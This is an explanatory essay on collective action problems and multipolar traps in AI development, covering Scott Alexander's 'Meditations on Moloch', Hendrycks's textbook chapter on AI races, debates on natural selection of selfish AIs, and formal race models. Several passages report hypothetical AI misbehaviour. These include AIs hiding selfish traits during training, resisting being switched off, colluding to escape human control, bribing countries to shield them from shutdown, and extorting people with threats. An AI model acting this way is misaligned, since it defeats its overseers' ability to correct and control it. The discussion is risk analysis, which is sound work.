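# Collective action problems and multipolar traps in AI development

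## The basic ideas and "Meditations on Moloch" (up to 2014)

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some researchers and writers argue that AI development is such a problem, because companies, nations and users could each make sensible choices for themselves and together cause a catastrophe that none of them wants.

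A company may cut short its safety tests because it expects a rival to release first, while the rival does the same for the same reason. Neither has to be reckless or malicious for this to happen. The tools for analysing such cases come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from research on shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. People who worry about advanced AI also call this pattern Moloch, after *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The essay is about multipolar traps, competitions in which anyone who sacrifices a shared value gains an edge, so everyone must sacrifice it or lose.

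### The prisoner's dilemma

Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. In Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), each suspect serves one year if both stay silent and three years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Each suspect cares only about their own sentence.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
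|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: 1 year, B: 1 year | A: 8 years, B: 0 years |
| **A confesses** | A: 0 years, B: 8 years | A: 3 years, B: 3 years |

If B stays silent, A serves one year by staying silent and none by confessing. If B confesses, A serves eight years by staying silent and three by confessing. Confessing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. B faces the same figures, so both confess and serve three years each.

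Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. If A alone switched to silence, A's sentence would rise from three years to eight. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either suspect could avoid a one-year sentence by confessing. Yet both suspects prefer mutual silence to mutual confession. Economists call an outcome Pareto inefficient if another possible outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Of the four outcomes, only mutual confession is Pareto inefficient. The two in which only one suspect confesses are not, because any change would send the suspect who walks free to prison.

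Letting the suspects talk beforehand does not solve the problem by itself, because each would still do better by breaking a promise to stay silent. Something has to change the payoffs. The best-known fix, as Alexander notes, is a mob boss who threatens to shoot anyone who confesses.

### From two prisoners to a thousand fish farms

Most real cases have many more than two parties. Alexander gives an example in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a critique of free-market politics that he wrote about five years before reposting it under that date. A thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company, share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers the profit of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. When all thousand farms pollute, each loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. A filter that stops all of a farm's waste costs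 $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

Let *k* be the number of other farms that run without filters. A farm that keeps its filter on earns 1,000 − 300 − *k*, or 700 − *k* dollars. If it switches the filter off, it earns 1,000 − *k* − 1, or 999 − *k* dollars. Switching it off earns the farm $299 more, whatever *k* is. (Alexander rounds this to $300, leaving out the dollar of damage that the farm does to itself.) Polluting is therefore a dominant strategy, as confessing is for the prisoners.

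In Alexander's example, a farmer named Steve is the first to switch off his filter. He earns $999 a month while everyone else earns $699, and the others begin to copy him. By the time four hundred farms have switched off, Steve earns $600, less than the $700 he earned when everybody filtered, and the farms that still filter earn $300. Even the polluters are worse off than at the start once more than three hundred farms have switched off, but no farm would earn more by turning its filter back on. The last farm with a filter loses $299 a month and can break even by switching it off. Each switched-off filter saves its owner $300 a month and does $1,000 of damage across the lake, $999 of it to other farmers.

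The farmers see where this is heading and sign a pact to use filters. One of them, Mike, refuses to sign and earns $999 while each signer earns $699, and the decline begins again. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the farmers fail because they cannot punish those who refuse to filter.

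The best-known name for this sort of problem comes from "The Tragedy of the Commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in 1968. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from the extra grazing, so every herdsman goes on adding animals until the grass is gone. A tragedy of the commons is a many-party collective action problem in which each user gains from overusing a shared resource and all share the harm. Hardin saw two solutions: dividing the resource into private property, or having the users accept coercion. Private property would not save the lake, because waste would drift across the boundaries between owners.

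The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage such resources in practice. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described Swiss villagers who had shared alpine meadows, and Spanish farmers who had shared irrigation water, for centuries, without selling the resource off or handing it to the state. She compared these successes with arrangements that had failed. The arrangements that lasted clearly defined the resource's boundaries and who had the right to use it. The rules suited local conditions, and the users had a say in changing them. The users, or people answerable to them, watched for cheating. Penalties began small and grew with repeated offences, users could settle disputes easily, and the government let them organise themselves. Larger resources needed small groups nested inside bigger ones. Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

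Ostrom's findings don't contradict the arithmetic of the lake, because her villagers changed that arithmetic by making cheating visible and then fining it. She did refute the idea that users can't manage a shared resource without an owner or a ruler. Her conditions also suggest that trouble is likely where outsiders can enter freely, where nobody can see what others are doing, or where no one has the authority to impose a fine.

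In the FAQ, Alexander answers the objection that fish farmers would simply keep their pact by pointing to wild fisheries. His chief example is the collapse of the northern cod off Canada, where fishermen saw the danger but none of them fished less, because competitors would have caught the fish instead. He thinks strict government quotas could have saved the stock. But Canada did set quotas for northern cod after it extended its fishing zone to 200 miles in 1977. Its scientists overestimated the stock, so the quotas were too high, and the government had to close the fishery in 1992.

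### The argument of the essay

Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. He builds the essay around the part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" that addresses Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. He reads the poem as answering the question of who keeps the current system going if everyone hates it. In his view nobody does; people follow their incentives, and the combined result is something that no one chose. He describes the system as a demon to emphasize how little it resembles an agent.

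Alexander begins with an invented country that has two rules. Every citizen must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Everyone hates the arrangement, but it endures because each citizen expects the others to enforce it. Alexander passes over a difference between this country and the fish farms. A fish farmer gains by switching off the filter even when certain that everyone else will keep theirs on, whereas a citizen of the shock country gains nothing by obeying once the others have stopped. A shared and credible expectation of change would therefore be enough to end the misery in the shock country, but not on the lake.

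"Meditations on Moloch" then gives fourteen examples and describes the general pattern behind them. In a competition to maximise one thing, competitors get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest die out. Eventually everyone's position relative to their rivals is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off in absolute terms. This repeats with each new chance until nothing is left to give up.

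The clearest example is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty to eat and spend their leisure making art. Their descendants multiply until the island can feed no more, and from then on some of each generation must die. One sect of rats gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and loses slightly fewer of its young than the rest. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. Rats who limit their litters or ration the island's nuts also die out.

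Alexander finds the pattern in sweatshops too. An owner may want to pay workers more, but higher wages would raise prices, and cheaper rivals would drive the firm out of business. Many of those rivals may be just as well-meaning, but none can raise wages without an ironclad guarantee that the others will not undercut them. He sees the same problem in military spending. By his figures, large countries spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on defence, and without a war the missiles sit unused in their silos, but a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

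The essay's rat example goes beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Prisoners and fish farmers reach the bad outcome by reasoning, but the rats can reach it without reasoning, because selection removes whoever holds on to the shared value. Even if most members of a population are kind and far-sighted, the outcome will be the same if the few who are neither outcompete the rest. This makes the argument harder to escape, but it applies only if sacrificing the value brings a real advantage and competition is tight enough to eliminate those who lack that advantage. Alexander allows for weaker competition in his last four examples, which include scientific journals that cannot move to more reliable methods and legislators who keep corporate subsidies alive, and where the result is waste rather than ruin.

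People still make art, so something must be holding the traps back. Alexander names four such restraints. One is spare resources. He compares the present age to the time after a whale carcass sinks to the sea floor, when the creatures that find it have plenty to eat until they multiply enough to finish it. Another is physical limits. A slave owner who denied people food and sleep would soon get no work out of them.

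Many competitions also reward those who satisfy people. Firms have to please customers and attract workers, and politicians have to please voters. Alexander considers this restraint fragile, and uses a coffee plantation in Ethiopia to explain why. The plantation has to grow good coffee and offer tolerable conditions, or it will lose its buyers and workers. But suppose it discovers a pesticide that raises the yield and makes coffee drinkers ill without their knowing the cause, or a baby boom brings five applicants for every job. Winning the competition would then no longer depend on serving people, and the plantation could sacrifice its customers' health in the first case or its workers' conditions in the second.

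Alexander trusts coordination more than any other restraint, and he defines it as agreements plus a way to enforce them. Governments, guilds, religions and groups of students who shun cheaters all have both.

He argues that technology will erode all of these. Drugs and tracking devices loosen the physical limits on exploitation. Humans take nine months to gestate and about eighteen years to raise, but minds running as software could copy themselves as fast as they could find hardware, and would use up any spare resources almost at once. Robots that do every job better and more cheaply would leave people with nothing to offer as workers and, without wages, nothing to offer as customers. Better propaganda would make winning votes depend less on serving voters. The internet helps people coordinate, but it also makes possible markets that no authority can trace or stop. A superintelligence (a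 machine far more capable than any human) would hold more power than everyone who might try to coordinate against it.

This part of the essay matters most for AI, but it has the least support. Alexander does not estimate how quickly any restraint is weakening, and a single invention can weaken one restraint and strengthen another. The cheap tracking that helps the slave owner in his example catch runaways would also help the fish farmers catch a neighbour who has turned off his filter.

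Alexander considers two remedies and finds both inadequate. A monarch has no rivals to beat and so could plan for everyone's good, but might turn out to be a Stalin. A society could wall itself off and renounce dangerous technology, but it would still have to survive competition from societies that did not. The remaining option is to put the whole world under one benevolent power, which he calls a Gardener. He takes the means from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine smart enough to design a smarter machine could set off a feedback loop so fast that one system ends up far ahead of everything else and permanently suppresses all competition. If that system shares human values, it would end the traps. If it was built to maximise some arbitrary quantity, everything else would be lost, which Alexander calls the ultimate trap. He writes that "we would be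 super-doomed" with several such systems at once, so his solution depends on there being a single winner.

### Replies to the essay

People who study the long-term future soon began reading the essay. In *Moloch*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, called the idea very interesting and wrote that the institute might try to research it. In a long rebuttal, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* (2015), Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, goes through the essay's examples one at a time and concludes that the problem is overrated.

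Artir's main objection is that Alexander assumes people are wholly selfish. Artir suggests that niceness can win if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100. In the shock country, someone would speak up at dinner with relatives, who would not kill a member of their own family. The family would agree that the system is nonsense, each member would talk to friends, and the rule would collapse. This story is plausible if none of the relatives informs on the others.

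In the lake example, a farmer who is 95 percent selfish would still pollute. One way to make that figure precise is to assume that the farmer values each dollar of a neighbour's profit at five cents of their own. Switching off the filter gains the farmer $299 and costs the neighbours $999 in total, which the farmer counts as a loss of about $50. The farmer would keep the filter on only if they valued a neighbour's dollar at more than about 30 cents. Mild altruism does solve the problem if the filter is cheap. Where selection is at work, as with the rats, it may not help at all, because the altruists are the ones who disappear.

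Artir also argues that true one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare, because people mostly meet again, and that smart players cooperate in repeated games. Suppose two prisoners play a game in which each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and each stays silent until the other confesses, then always confesses. If both stay silent throughout, each serves 1/(1 − *p*) years on average. A prisoner who confesses now serves no time for this round but three years for every later one, an average of 3*p*/(1 − *p*) in total. Silence is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one third. A thousand farmers could in principle use the same threat, but 999 of them would have to ruin themselves to punish one neighbour who costs each of them a dollar, and do so again whenever a filter broke by accident. The small, rising fines that Ostrom found achieve the same result far more cheaply.

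Some of Artir's evidence concerns how tight real competition is. In early 2000 PayPal and its rival X.com were competing so hard that many PayPal staff worked hundred-hour weeks. The two companies' leaders, afraid that a market crash would ruin them both, agreed to merge. Artir also cites research that found no race to the bottom between countries in pollution control, and notes that nuclear stockpiles had fallen and that the United States was spending a shrinking share of its income on defence. The pollution findings are hard to reconcile with the view that these traps occur everywhere. The military evidence is weaker now, because world military spending rose every year from 2015 to 2024.

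Another complaint, and a fair one, is that Alexander's "Moloch" lumps together ignorance, irrationality, bad incentives and the quirks of human biology. Alexander includes an auction whose rules lead people to pay $10 for a one-dollar bill, and Artir observes that one bystander could stop it by explaining the rules. The fish farmers already understand their position, so an explanation would not change what they do.

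Artir proposes a contract that binds the farmers only if all thousand sign. Signing is safe because a farmer who signs pays nothing unless everyone else signs too, while refusing leaves everyone with zero. Once the contract is in force, a court fines anybody who switches off their filter. This works in theory, but it gives every farmer a veto. Artir considers a holdout who demands a payment *P* from each of the others, and so ends up with 700 + 999*P* dollars while they keep 700 − *P*. With one such holdout, the farmers together still earn $700,000 a month, but if fifty try it, they may never reach a deal.

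Alexander had already answered schemes of this type in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*. Discussing neighbours who want to keep dangerous wasps out of their town, he argues that an association with binding rules, dues and penalties is a government under another name. Artir disagrees, arguing that people can make and enforce particular rules without an all-purpose sovereign, and Ostrom's villages support that view. But both positions rely on enforcement. Chris Waterguy made this point in a comment under the Nintil post, using the example of the fishery at Port Lameron Harbor, where local fishers have no ruler but use coercion, holding some eleven miles of coast as their own and actively defending it against outsiders.

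Artir concedes that nobody yet knows how to solve the problems of software minds that copy themselves without limit and a superintelligence with bad goals, and that the claim that people are "mostly safe" holds only until these arrive. So the two writers disagree chiefly about the present. On the future, Artir objects that Alexander's remedy involves two hard tasks, building a superintelligence and then making it good, and would rather rely on many overlapping institutions and a little altruism.

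Neither of them examines the race to build the first superintelligence. If developers believe Alexander that it could permanently suppress every rival, they have a strong reason to build it first, and a reason to skimp on safety if someone else is close behind. That race fits his definition of a multipolar trap, and it would be under way before any Gardener existed to stop it.

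## The textbook argument about AI races (2023 to 2024)

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, uses chapter 7 of his textbook, "Collective Action Problems", to examine the race that Alexander and Artir left out. He also considers a world in which many AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little human supervision) deal with one another. He argues that making each AI system reliable would not be enough, because reliable systems and sensible people can still produce disasters together.

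One of Hendrycks's examples is a forest in northern California where the trees average more than 350 feet tall. If they were all 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light and use far less energy to grow. Nothing is wrong with any single tree, and in the same way, several countries could each own a defence AI that faithfully protects its owner and still end up in a war that none of them wanted.

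The chapter's claims about races between companies and between countries, and most of its reasons why countries might fight over AI, assume only ordinary competition between people. Its claims about extortion by AIs, favouritism among AIs, and the evolution of selfish AIs assume AI agents that act largely on their own.

### Why racers may accept a high risk

Hendrycks doubts that convincing the racers of the danger would be enough to stop them. A company may knowingly accept a high risk of catastrophe because the alternative is to lose. He illustrates this with an attrition model similar to chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the model, two companies compete for a prize by bidding the probability of catastrophe they will tolerate. The higher bidder wins unless the catastrophe happens, and both bear the risk. Hendrycks reports that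 if the catastrophe is as bad for a company as the prize is good, the two will push each other up to a risk of about one third.

Hendrycks does not show his working, but a simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose each company has an even chance of winning a prize worth *X*, and each would lose *X* in a catastrophe, which has probability *p*. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)*X*/2 − *pX* to each company, which falls to zero when *p* is one third. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad as the prize is good, racing would stop being worthwhile at 1/21, or about 5 percent. The high figure therefore depends on companies valuing victory about as much as survival, which Hendrycks thinks market pressure may lead them to do. Companies that underestimate the danger will also tend to make the highest bids, which could push the risk higher still.

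### Repeated play

Like Artir, Hendrycks considers rivals who meet repeatedly. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The most successful was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

Tit-for-tat succeeds without ever beating its partner. In a match of six rounds, with the same prison terms as in the one-off game, two tit-for-tat players serve six years each. A tit-for-tat player who meets someone who always confesses serves 23 years, and the other serves 15. Two players who always confess serve 18 each. Tit-for-tat does better on average than always confessing once just over a third of the possible partners also play it. In matches of fifty rounds, about 5 percent would be enough.

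Cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. That removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation also fails if too few of the other players cooperate. A single mistake can lead two tit-for-tat players to retaliate in turn, which a more generous version of the strategy avoids by sometimes forgiving a defection.

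Hendrycks applies the model to the first chatbots based on large language models. Some companies held theirs back for safety reasons, such as the risk of spreading misinformation. Others released first and won public attention and investment, and the companies that had waited then rushed out their own. He treats the early releases as defections. But he names no companies and does not measure how much safety work anyone skipped, so his example illustrates the mechanism without showing how strong it is. Retaliation also works badly here, because a company that answers a rushed release with another one punishes its rival but exposes the public to a second unsafe product. If one lead proved decisive, as Alexander expects of superintelligence, there would be no later round in which to retaliate.

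Countries face what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One country arms for its own defence, its neighbour cannot be sure of the purpose and arms in response, and both end up poorer and less safe. Hendrycks's example is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a military AI race, countries would also have a reason to give up human control, because forces that wait for human approval may react too slowly.

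Repeated play can also reward extortion. An extortionist usually reciprocates but sometimes defects against a cooperative partner, rarely enough that the partner still does best by cooperating. The extortionist outscores its partner in most matches. But two extortionists do badly against each other, so the strategy lasts only where they seldom meet. Hendrycks worries that AI agents could make threats on a scale no human criminal could match, for example by simulating conscious minds and threatening to torture them. An AI that cared impartially about everyone might be especially easy to blackmail this way. He allows that the probability may be low. The tournaments show that extortion can succeed, but they cannot show whether AIs will make such threats or whether simulated minds could suffer.

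### The automated economy and flash wars

Companies deciding whether to automate are in much the same position as the fish farmers. Let *b* be what each company gains if people remain in control of the economy, and *c* the cost of employing people for work that AI could do more cheaply. If every company keeps its human workers, each gets *b* − *c*. A company that automates alone gets *b*, because its own choice barely affects who controls the economy. If all companies automate, each gets 0, which is worse than *b* − *c* as long as *b* is larger than *c*.

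In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper on which the chapter draws, Hendrycks describes how the handover might happen. At first, a company checks its AI's work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as "plan a new marketing campaign", and gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold out lose business to competitors that delegate more to AI. Users also save effort by letting an AI handle tasks, but over time they may lose the ability to manage without it, and as the world speeds up they may have no time to make decisions themselves. Eventually, people might no longer be able to steer the economy or safely switch off the systems that run it.

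The AIs in this story don't have to be disloyal, but they do have to be good enough to replace managers as well as clerks. The harm also has to come late and fall on everyone. If an unsupervised AI soon lost its company a lot of money, that company would have a selfish reason to keep people in charge.

A flash war would be much quicker. Suppose several countries let AI systems retaliate against attacks without waiting for human approval. One system mistakes something harmless for an attack and strikes back. The other countries' systems detect a real strike and respond, and the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. Hendrycks argues that keeping people involved might not help, because if the AI only told soldiers to retaliate, everyone's safety would depend on the soldiers disobeying. Ordinary rivalry could lead countries to install such systems, but a flash war requires AIs with real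 authority over weapons.

### Five routes to cooperation

Hendrycks considers five mechanisms that make cooperation possible. Four come from a 2006 paper by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, and the fifth is institutions. In the table, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the recipient.

| Mechanism | When it supports cooperation | How it could go wrong among AIs |
|---|---|---|
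| Direct reciprocity: helping those who may return the favour | *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of meeting again | AIs prefer to deal with other AIs, which can repay them faster than people can |
| Indirect reciprocity: helping in order to earn a good reputation | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing another's reputation | AIs threaten people's reputations, or find that a ruthless reputation pays |
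| Group selection: cooperative groups outcompete others | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the largest group size and *m* the number of groups | AIs help their own group and treat people as outsiders |
| Kin selection: helping relatives | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is how closely related the two are | AIs favour copies and variants of themselves |
| Institutions: rules that reward cooperation and punish defection | The penalty outweighs the gain from defecting | AIs corrupt human institutions, or run their own without people |

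If the giver of a favour loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, for example, direct reciprocity can support the favour when the chance of meeting again is above 25 percent. People would make poor partners for a fast AI, because they might need hours to return a favour that another AI could return in seconds.

Reciprocity could also turn people against one another. Hendrycks imagines that an autonomous AI has caused a catastrophe and that governments want to shut down all such systems. The AIs offer rewards to any country that protects them. Each country that accepts weakens the coalition against the AIs, which gives the next country more reason to switch sides.

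Hendrycks illustrates the role of institutions with an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Peace is worth 5 to each of two countries, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 10, being the victim is worth −100, and war is worth −50 to each side. Attacking is the dominant strategy. If an outside authority fines a successful attacker 15, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth −5 and peace becomes the better choice. (The chapter's table without such an authority values peace at 105, because it includes gains from trade. At that value neither country would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour, so peace, once it existed, would last without an authority.) The authority must be strong enough to collect the fine. Hendrycks suggests that people might one day need a powerful AI, or a group of them, to restrain other AIs, but warns that these could collude and escape human control.

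These dangers, apart from failures of human institutions, arise only if AIs pursue interests of their own. An AI that just wanted to serve its user would not need a favour in return.

### Why rational parties fight

Even parties who know that fighting is wasteful sometimes fight. Hendrycks explains this with bargaining theory, which the political scientist James Fearon applied to war in 1995. In the chapter's example, a customer trips in a shop and sues the owner. The customer has a 60 percent chance of winning $40,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000 in fees. On average, the customer would gain $14,000 from a trial and the owner would lose $34,000. Both would prefer any settlement between those figures. The $20,000 gap equals the combined fees that a trial would waste.

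Poor information can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides would accept. A customer who thinks they have a 90 percent chance of winning will reject anything below $26,000, while an owner who puts the customer's chance at 20 percent will pay no more than $18,000. Countries could misjudge each other's AI in the same way, because it is hard to know how powerful a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be. Countries may also bluff.

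Three other problems can prevent a deal even when both sides know the facts:

- **Power shifts.** If AI is making one country stronger, that country cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.
- **First-strike advantage.** If attacking first greatly improves the odds, as it might in cyberwarfare, neither side can rely on the other to wait.
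- **Indivisible stakes.** If one AI training system would let its owner dominate the world, dividing its computing power could destroy the advantage that made it worth having. A payment to the loser would help only if it was worth more than the system.

People could go to war over AI for any of these reasons, even if no AI acted on its own. The part about information also softens the chapter's earlier doubts about persuasion. Hendrycks writes that if the United States and China understood the risks better, they might see that slowing down was in their own interest. Persuasion can help if the two parties have overestimated what winning is worth, but not if they already understand that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

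### The evolutionary argument

The chapter's final argument, that natural selection will favour selfish AIs, comes from Hendrycks's 2023 paper. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for selection, none of which requires genes: the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three. Developers build many different models and reuse designs and data from earlier ones, and some models spread much further than others.

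The population geneticist George Price described the resulting change with an equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E<sub>*w*</sub>(Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a trait, Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and *w* is relative fitness, the number of successors an individual leaves compared with the average. The first term, a covariance, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term is the average difference in the trait between individuals and their successors, weighted toward individuals with more successors.

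Suppose half of all AI models are hard to switch off, and these have a relative fitness of 1.2 while the others have 0.8. The first term is then 0.1. If successors are faithful copies, the share of models that are hard to switch off rises from 50 to 60 percent in one generation. But if developers remove the trait from one in six of the successors that would have inherited it, the second term is −0.1 and the share stays at 50 percent. The equation shows how a trait spreads, but not which traits will be fit or what developers will do about them.

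Hendrycks's argument that natural selection could make AIs selfish has two premises: selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and it may become a dominant force in AI development. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that an AI is selfish in this sense if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that they understand less well, because this reduces human control.

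He gives several reasons to expect such traits to spread. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it may earn more for its owner. A system that a business cannot easily remove will outlast one that it can. Considerate AIs would lose out to more selfish ones, as Alexander's artistic rats did. AI generations could also be very short, so the change could happen quickly.

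The textbook describes a similar pressure on developers. OpenAI began as a non-profit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 because it needed money. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which then became commercial too. Ordinary competition is enough to create this pressure, because companies change what they do when they expect to lose, even if none goes bankrupt. Selfishness in AIs becomes a serious danger only once they can act on their own.

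### Domestication as a reply

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by not breeding from aggressive animals. Selection in the wild is blind and usually favors animals that put themselves first, but people control the reproduction of domesticated animals and can select for whatever traits they like. So far AI is domesticated in this sense, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

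Boudry and Friederich also argue that the standard picture of evolution fits AI development poorly because companies borrow ideas from rivals as well as from their own earlier models, and engineers can redesign a system in one large step, with some idea of what the change will do. They warn that domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, since an army could select AIs for killing just as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

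They do not think competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators demand it. Nuclear power has become safer too. They grant that AI has far more uses than either technology and is harder to understand, but point out that breeders shaped animals long before anyone knew about DNA.

The airline comparison is imperfect because passengers who choose a dangerous airline risk their own lives, whereas a company that buys a reckless AI may put most of the risk on outsiders. Such customers would put little pressure on developers to make AI safe. Nuclear power is a closer match, because an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity, but its safety owes much to strict regulation.

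Hendrycks had already argued that artificial selection might fail, because developers who remove selfish traits may end up with less competitive systems, and because an AI that understands its situation may hide those traits during training. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For evolution to be responsible, the trait would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer about hidden motives, but it is less convincing about traits that customers can see and choose, such as being so useful that no business dares to switch the system off.

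The two sides agree that if AIs "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection would favour the drives that Hendrycks fears. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry treats this route to dangerous AI as better founded than the more popular argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself because it cannot achieve its goals once switched off.

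Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will keep control of how AIs reproduce. Racing could weaken that control, because a company that let AIs design and release their own successors might move faster than one whose staff approved every step. Boudry and Friederich expect that highly intelligent AIs in this position would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. But those AIs would then have replaced people as the breeders, choosing the next generation's traits by their own criteria.

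## Which game the AI race is: formal models from 2016 to 2026

Hendrycks's warnings about racing (developing AI as fast as possible, even if that makes it less safe) assume that a developer does better by racing, even though it may lose as much as anyone if it loses control of its AI. The fish farmers, by contrast, bear almost none of the damage they do. Whether a developer would race despite the risk to itself depends on the payoffs, and researchers have built mathematical models to work out which payoffs produce which game.

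### How rivals trade safety for speed

Much later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

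Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if the figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because winning then depends more on capability than on cutting safety.

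With μ = 2 and the greatest enmity the model allows (*e* = 1), the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When the teams know everything, the leader's lead over the second team limits how much safety it can maintain. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more leaves none. Ignorance is safer in this model because no team finds out that it is in a close race.

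Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that the stronger state can lose. In this version, a race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless small leads almost settle the result. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and this usually outweighs the added danger when they learn they are close. States may also start a race because they don't know how capable their rivals are. The paper cites Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build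 one.

In both models, every team takes part in the race, and at the highest level of enmity the models allow, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. The models can be used to estimate how much safety rivals give up once they are racing, but not to show whether a developer who feared extinction would rather hold back.

### When a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game

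Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or pace, which means holding back the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In this invented example, each gets 4 if both pace and 3 if both race. A lone racer gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If anyone races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each of them 20. The expected payoffs are then:

| | B paces | B races |
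|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −20*p*, B: 10 − 20*p* |
| **A races** | A: 10 − 20*p*, B: −20*p* | A: 3 − 20*p*, B: 3 − 20*p* |

At *p* = 0.1, the expected loss from disaster is 2. If B paces, A gets 4 by pacing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is the dominant strategy for both, but they get 1 each if both race and 4 each if both pace, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

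At *p* = 0.4 the expected loss is 8. Racing against a rival that paces now yields 2, which is less than the 4 from pacing. Against a rival that races, racing still yields more than pacing (−5 rather than −8). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and both parties prefer mutual pacing. The game changes at *p* = 0.3, where 10 − 20*p* equals 4.

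That point depends on how bad the disaster would be. If the loss were 60 instead of 20, the game would change at *p* = 0.1. A developer that put the loss from extinction at 600 would need to believe only that *p* was above 0.01 for the game to change.

An assurance game does not guarantee cooperation, because pacing alone is the worst result. At *p* = 0.4, A should pace only if it thinks B is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. At *p* = 0.6, a one-in-three chance is enough.

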